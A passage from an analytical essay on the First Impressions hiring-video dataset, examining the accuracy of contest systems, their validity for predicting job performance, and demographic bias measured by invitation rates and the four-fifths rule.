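The Delft team probably lost more accuracy by limiting itself to a small set of features that people can understand than by combining them in a linear model. The chapter lists a system by Gorbova and colleagues that used similar features with a neural network and reached 0.894, slightly less than the extended Delft version. Another team, ROCHCI, combined predefined features of the face, voice and words with a more complex model and scored 0.9018, which removes 17 percent of the error. The winner used thousands of features that no recruiter could interpret.

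Readers who try to check these figures against the overview paper will run into a problem with its formula for accuracy:

A = 1 − (1/N) Σ|tᵢ − pᵢ| / Σ|tᵢ − t̄|

Here tᵢ is the label of clip i, pᵢ the prediction, t̄ the average label and N the number of clips. For the mean predictor the two sums are equal, so with 2,000 test clips the formula gives 0.9995, but the reported score is 0.8817. The reported scores match the chapter's simpler definition, one minus the mean absolute error. Without the 1/N, the printed formula would have given the mean predictor 0 and the winner 0.33, the proportions in the table. That version would have been a more informative measure.

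It is also uncertain how well the systems would do with new people. The organizers split the data by clip rather than by source video, so 84 percent of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. Escalante and colleagues reply that such clips come from different moments, so the pose, camera position and behavior can vary a good deal. But the speaker is still the same, and often the room is too.

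The interviewability scores of clips from the same video have an average standard deviation of 0.064. If the scores follow a bell curve, a program could recognize the speaker, repeat the score of another clip from the same video, and be off by only about 0.08 or 0.09 on average. That is close to the winner's average error of 0.0791. The winning system's features described faces and backgrounds in great detail, so it may have worked this way, though the similar errors don't prove it. The overview paper has no separate results for unfamiliar speakers, and the winner's lead over the Delft system might well be smaller on them.

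Programs can clearly pick up part of what the workers responded to. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) lists R² values from 0.34 to 0.54 for the trait predictions of the 2016 contest, which used the same clips. But when Kaya's team adapted the winning system to sort clips into those above and below the average interviewability score, it was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. An employer who used it for yes-or-no decisions would get nearly one in four wrong, even judged by the crowd's own preferences.

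Much of the information the programs used was visual. A version given only the first frame of each clip sorted 71 percent of the clips correctly. The organizers' two models that used only the transcripts reached 0.8845 and 0.8865, barely above the mean predictor. *Towards Job Screening and Personality Traits Estimation From Video Transcriptions* describes a later text-only model that reached 0.8910, about 8 percent less error than the mean predictor. The weak transcript results are not surprising, since fifteen seconds of talk about an unrelated subject may contain little that bears on a job, but they do fit the suspicion that workers were reacting to how people looked.

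### From first impressions to job performance

An employer ultimately wants to know who will do the job well, and that is hard to measure too. Many organizations use supervisors' ratings because these are easy to get. Liem and colleagues imagine a supervisor who enjoys chatting about football and gives higher ratings to employees who do the same. An algorithm trained on those ratings would learn to select football fans. Sales figures or customer satisfaction avoid this problem, but they can miss how someone affects colleagues. An employee with excellent individual results may do more harm than good by spoiling the team's atmosphere.

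In 2018, Liem and colleagues found studies in which algorithmic scores correlated with personality or interview performance, but "scarce" evidence that the scores predicted job performance. Other people's ratings of personality had predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, which is a reason to take outsiders' impressions seriously. However, ratings by strangers who have watched someone for 15 seconds may not predict it as well.

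Hickman and colleagues tested what automated interviews measure, using 1,073 mock video interviews in three samples. Interviewees rated their own personality, and observers rated them after watching the videos. The researchers then trained models on the interviewees' words, voices and faces to predict either the self-ratings or the observers' ratings. Within each sample, they tested the models on interviews left out of the training. The predictions correlated with the observers' ratings at 0.40 on average, but with the self-ratings at only 0.12.

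The result for conscientiousness is especially awkward for employers because that trait matters most for work. The models' predictions of self-rated conscientiousness were no better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.01. Self-ratings and observers' ratings also hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.33 for extraversion. This does not show that the observers were wrong, because self-ratings can also be inaccurate. But a model trained on observers' ratings learns to reproduce their impressions, and strangers seem to see a person's conscientiousness very differently from how the person sees it. The models trained on observers' ratings did predict some academic outcomes, such as grades or test scores, but the study had no data on job performance.

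Ready-made tools can be less valid. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) found no evidence that one such tool measured extraversion or conscientiousness. Its neuroticism scores correlated with other ratings in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

The most direct evidence on job performance comes from HireVue, a company that sells automated interviews. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues used real applicants' interviews to build models that score 15 competencies, such as problem solving and composure. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. At least two trained raters scored each answer against written examples of good and poor responses, and the models used only the transcripts. The models' scores correlated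 with the raters' at 0.66 on average. In five organizations, the average interview score correlated with measures of job performance at 0.24.

A correlation of 0.24 means the scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in performance. That is modest but useful to an employer with many applicants, and the true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not correct for errors in the performance measures or for the narrower range of people who get hired. The evidence that the scores measure 15 separate competencies is weaker. Scores for different competencies correlated with one another at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated more strongly with the other competencies' scores than with the raters' judgments of communication. As with the contest labels, many of the separate scores may reflect a general impression.

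This study shows that an automated interview can have some criterion validity, but it provides little support for a system trained on the First Impressions data. HireVue's applicants answered structured questions about work, and trained raters judged their answers. The contest used casual clips and untrained raters, and its most accurate systems relied heavily on faces.

The case for using word counts as a hint of mental ability has also become weaker. Wicaksana and Liem relied on Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who had concluded in 1998 that tests of mental ability were among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hire, whose test scores usually vary less than those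 of all applicants, and earlier researchers had adjusted the correlations upward too much to make up for this. Structured interviews came out on top in the new estimates, at 0.42. (HireVue's 0.24 is not directly comparable, since it is uncorrected.)

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to infer the Big Five from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates, and found that the results predicted pay and seniority, among other things. These are signs of career success, which is not the same as doing a job well. Pay and promotion depend partly on how other people react to someone, so the software may have predicted careers by picking up the same kind of first impression that the crowdworkers formed.

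## Fairness: whose preferences the system learns

A system trained on the crowdworkers' choices learns to prefer the people they preferred. Researchers call this bias, but they use the same word for at least three different things:

- a difference in the labels, as when one group's clips have lower interviewability scores on average
- a difference in a model's errors, as when it scores one group lower than the crowdworkers did
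- a difference in selection rates, as when an employer who uses the model invites a smaller share of one group

Equal errors across groups and equal scores across groups don't always occur together. An employer using a model that predicted every label exactly would still invite groups at unequal rates if their labels differed. The mean predictor gives everyone the same score and so favors no group, but it overestimates groups whose labels are below average.

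Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, explain that psychologists use the word "bias" only for systematic errors that affect groups differently. Under professional guidelines in psychology, unequal outcomes alone do not prove bias, because applicants from two groups may really differ in their qualifications. But unequal outcomes should prompt a closer look for such errors.

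Nobody can use the First Impressions data to check whether a gap in ratings between groups reflects a difference in job performance, because nobody knows how well the speakers would have done in a job. The gap shows whom the crowd preferred, but the reason could be prejudice or something else about the clips. For example, women could have scored higher partly because they filmed themselves in better light.

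### Whom the crowdworkers preferred

To look for such gaps, the organizers added each speaker's gender and apparent ethnicity to the data. Escalante and colleagues then counted a speaker as "invited" if the interviewability score was above average, as it was in about half the 8,000 training and validation clips.

| Group | Share of all clips | Correlation with interviewability | Invitation rate |
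|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 0.069 | 0.560 |
| Men | 45% | −0.069 | 0.495 |
| Asian | 3% | 0.015 | 0.562 |
| Caucasian | 86% | 0.052 | 0.539 |
| African-American | 11% | −0.068 | 0.444 |

All the correlations are below 0.1 in size, so each grouping explains less than one percent of the variation in scores. But a correlation also depends on the size of the group. African-American speakers appear in only 11 percent of the clips, so even a large gap between their scores and everyone else's would explain little of the overall variation. Their correlation of −0.068 corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations, while a correlation of almost the same size for women, who make up about half the collection, corresponds to a gap of only 0.14 standard deviations.

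Escalante and colleagues conclude that the gender bias is stronger than the ethnic bias. This holds for extraversion and openness, which have correlations of 0.207 and 0.169 with being female, but the gap in invitations is larger between Caucasian and African-American speakers (9.5 percentage points) than between women and men (6.5 points).

Jacques Junior and colleagues looked at the crowdworkers' raw choices between an African-American and a Caucasian speaker. The preference for interviewing the Caucasian speaker was stronger when both speakers were women, at 54.4 percent of choices, than when both were men, at 51.2 percent. The separate figures above do not show this difference.

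Age had opposite effects for the two sexes. Among speakers of working age, the invitation rate for women was highest at 19 to 24 and then fell, while the rate for men rose steadily. Escalante and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers were responding to likability in women and to apparent experience and authority in men. They report correlations between age and interviewability of 0.126 for men and 0.074 for women. The correlation for women should be negative if their scores generally fell with age, so a minus sign may be missing. Jacques Junior and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method, using software to estimate the ages of Caucasian speakers. The crowdworkers tended to choose the older of two men but the younger of two women.

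### From labels to predictions

Liem and colleagues warn that "perfectly performing systems" trained on these labels would have the same biases. (The printed sentence says "inhibit", evidently a slip for "exhibit".) If a model matches all its labels, every group's average prediction equals its average label, so any gap between groups remains. The model needs no explicit data on who is a woman or who is African-American, because faces and voices carry that information.

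Liem and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses potential chief executives and learns from data from the first half of the twentieth century. It might infer that only a Caucasian man can do the job. This would match whom companies appointed at the time, so a high accuracy score would not reveal the bias.

The winning system repeated much of the age pattern. Its predictions for men followed the labels, with very similar invitation rates for men over 25. The predicted rate for women also rose and then fell with age, but it peaked at 25 to 32 instead of 19 to 24. The predictions were furthest from the labels for speakers aged 14 to 18 or over 60, especially women. These two age groups make up only 3.5 percent of the data, so the system had few examples to learn from.

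### When only a few are invited

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US guidelines from 1978, compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, a substantial disadvantage for one group. Hickman and colleagues explain that substantial adverse impact counts as initial evidence of discrimination. An employer can respond by showing that the selection procedure is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. That would be hard to show with labels that nobody has compared with job performance.

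In the First Impressions labels, African-American speakers have the lowest invitation rate and Asian speakers the highest:

0.444 / 0.562 = 0.79

This narrowly fails the rule. The ratio to the Caucasian rate is 0.444 / 0.539 = 0.82, which would pass. The result therefore depends on a group with only about 240 of the 8,000 clips, and a few different choices by the crowdworkers could have reversed it.

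More importantly, these rates describe an employer who invites about half of all applicants. Most employers invite far fewer, and a small gap between the groups' average scores then makes a larger relative difference to their invitation rates. The table illustrates this with calculated, not observed, figures. The calculation assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The two invitation rates then imply that the Caucasian average is about 0.24 standard deviations higher.

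| Caucasian speakers invited | African-American speakers invited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 53.9% (from the labels) | 44.4% (from the labels) | 0.82 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 0.64 |

The labels are the same in every row, and only the cutoff changes. De Corte and Lievens (2005) studied this kind of risk for tests on which the difference between groups is already known, in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*.

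Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how the rule spread from employment law into software toolkits for checking algorithms, which adopted it as a general fairness metric. They also discuss the confusion that results when people bring this simplified version back into legal settings. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, recommend using several measures together, since people who build or audit a model have more information than a single ratio captures. For instance, they could calculate the ratio for every cutoff an employer might plausibly use.

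### Is the data to blame?

According to Liem and colleagues, algorithms typically cause socially undesirable effects for one of two reasons: the input data are biased, or people wrongly treat the predictions as the absolute truth. The effect of the cutoff suggests that this list is incomplete. An employer who knows the scores are imperfect and uses them only as a rough guide could still create a much larger disparity by inviting ten percent of applicants instead of half.

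The gap between groups also widened when the organizers turned choices into scores. In pairs of one African-American and one Caucasian speaker, the crowdworkers chose the Caucasian speaker for an interview 53.0 percent of the time. In the same pairs, the Caucasian speaker had the higher interviewability score 56.8 percent of the time and the African-American speaker 41.4 percent, with the rest tied. Jacques Junior and colleagues found similar increases in other comparisons and warn that the conversion may magnify bias.

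Part of the increase comes from how they counted. Suppose every Caucasian speaker had a score just high enough to win 53 percent of comparisons with any African-American speaker. The raw choices would split 53 to 47, but the Caucasian speaker would have the higher score in every pair. Counting who has the higher score ignores the size of the difference, so the increase would appear even though the conversion had not exaggerated anyone's score. Employers who rank applicants and invite those at the top also ignore the size of the difference, so the increase could still affect real decisions.

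Models can change the bias again. Researchers later rebuilt the winning system and ROCHCI's entry and compared the systems' predictions for the test clips with the labels. The labels had passed the four-fifths rule for men, but the predictions failed it in several comparisons because both systems increased women's advantage. The winning system's predictions also failed the rule for African-American speakers.

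One likely reason is that the predictions varied less than the labels. If a model picks up differences between groups more easily than differences between individuals, the gap between groups grows relative to the overall spread and has more influence on who ends up above the cutoff.

The result for Asian speakers is harder to explain by biased labels. The crowdworkers had rated them slightly higher than Caucasian speakers, but both rebuilt systems rated them lower. Only about 180 of the 6,000 training clips show Asian speakers, so the systems may have learned rules that suited the majority but worked badly for this group. The test set also has few Asian speakers, so the result could partly be chance. The researchers could not guarantee that their versions matched the originals exactly. They also contacted 29 companies that sell automated selection tools and learned that one had used the First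 Impressions data in training its own model.

Jacques Junior and colleagues summarize experiments on the same clips by Shen Yan, Di Huang and Mohammad Soleymani, who found that different kinds of input, such as images and sound, produced different patterns of bias, and that combining them introduced more bias. To reduce it, Yan and colleagues proposed balancing the groups in the training data. They also proposed adversarial learning, which trains a model to make its predictions while preventing a second model from identifying which group a person belongs to.

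Another possible remedy is to remove the features that reveal gender. Booth, Hickman and Subburaj (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tried this on automated video interviews. It left little bias in models that used words or voices, but made those models somewhat less accurate, and it did not make the visual model fair. A model based only on words balanced accuracy and fairness almost as well as one that combined all the inputs, which gives employers another reason not to analyze faces.

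*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) tests how much correcting biased labels helps, using questionnaires and interview transcripts from one organization. The experiments added more high performers from minority groups to the training data, by repeating real cases or creating artificial ones. The more adverse impact there was in the training data, the more there was in the model's predictions, as Liem and colleagues would expect. But removing all of it from the training data reduced the model's adverse impact only slightly and tended to make the model less accurate. This suggests that biased labels are not the main problem. A model can learn to favor long answers even from perfectly balanced labels, and so disadvantage a group whose members give shorter ones.

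Liem and colleagues could reply that under-representation is also a defect in the data, and they mention in their introduction that minorities may suffer most when historical data include few of them. This reply answers the objection about Asian speakers, but not the ones about cutoffs, score conversion and the choice of inputs. An employer who accepted the chapter's diagnosis might clean the data and remind recruiters that the scores are fallible, but still miss these causes.

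### Algorithms as mirrors

Liem and colleagues suggest using algorithms as "mirrors", which are meant to reproduce human bias so that an organization can examine it. If a model trained on past decisions consistently prefers young women and older men, the organization can see that pattern in its judgments and ask whether they serve their purpose. The chapter recommends looking for such problems before building a complete decision system on the data.

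However, the clearest evidence of bias in the First Impressions data did not require a model. Escalante and colleagues compared average labels and invitation rates, and Jacques Junior and colleagues counted the crowdworkers' choices. An employer with records of past decisions and applicants' demographic groups could make similar comparisons in a spreadsheet. The rebuilt systems would have been a misleading guide to this bias, because they showed a preference against Asian speakers that was not in the labels.

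A model could still help show which cues people respond to. The Delft system seems better suited to this than to screening applicants, because its weights connect scores to features such as smiles and word counts. But it was only a little more accurate than the mean predictor, so it misses most of what influenced the crowdworkers. The winning system captured more of their preferences but is much harder to interpret.

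### Would a recruiter correct the bias?

Liem and colleagues want algorithms to make only a rough first selection, after which a human assessor takes over. They say this does not require an exact ranking, and that it may be enough to know that an applicant belongs in the "upper quadrant". This is sensible given how imprecise the scores are. But their main argument for human control is that the people involved will not accept a system without it, which does not show that an assessor would notice or correct a biased recommendation.

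In the arrangement they describe, the assessor would have little opportunity to do so. Suppose 800 Caucasian and 100 African-American people apply, and the algorithm uses the cutoff from the earlier illustration that admits 25 percent of the Caucasian group. The shortlist contains 200 Caucasian and 18 African-American applicants. A recruiter who treats both groups alike and invites half of each ends up with 100 and 9. The ratio of the two selection rates is still 0.72, because the recruiter never saw the people the algorithm left out.

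Better explanations of individual scores would not reveal this either, although Escalante and colleagues hope that explanations will alert decision makers to biases in the data. The Delft report on one applicant lists words and facial movements, and every entry could be correct while the system as a whole favors one group. A recruiter would need to see each group's selection rate and review a sample of rejected applicants as well as the shortlist.

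There is also a serious case for giving recruiters less discretion. In a 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and admissions decisions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that using a formula to combine information about candidates predicted job performance about 50 percent better than expert judgment did, even though the experts often had more information. A recruiter who overrules a good formula may therefore make the selection less accurate, and may introduce personal prejudices that were not in the formula.

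Liem and colleagues doubt this advantage, because algorithms that learn from human biases may be no "more consistent" than hiring managers. They seem to confuse consistency with fairness. A fixed program is consistent however biased it is. This consistency makes its bias easier to measure than that of a dozen recruiters with different preferences, but it also means that the same people lose out every time, possibly at several companies if those companies all buy the same product.

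Kuncel's result offers little support for systems trained on the First Impressions data. A formula's advantage comes from combining information that predicts performance, such as test results, but these systems combine cues to what a crowd liked. Even for better tools, Zhang and Hickman (2023) conclude that machine learning is unlikely to eliminate adverse impact, though it may help reduce it in small steps.
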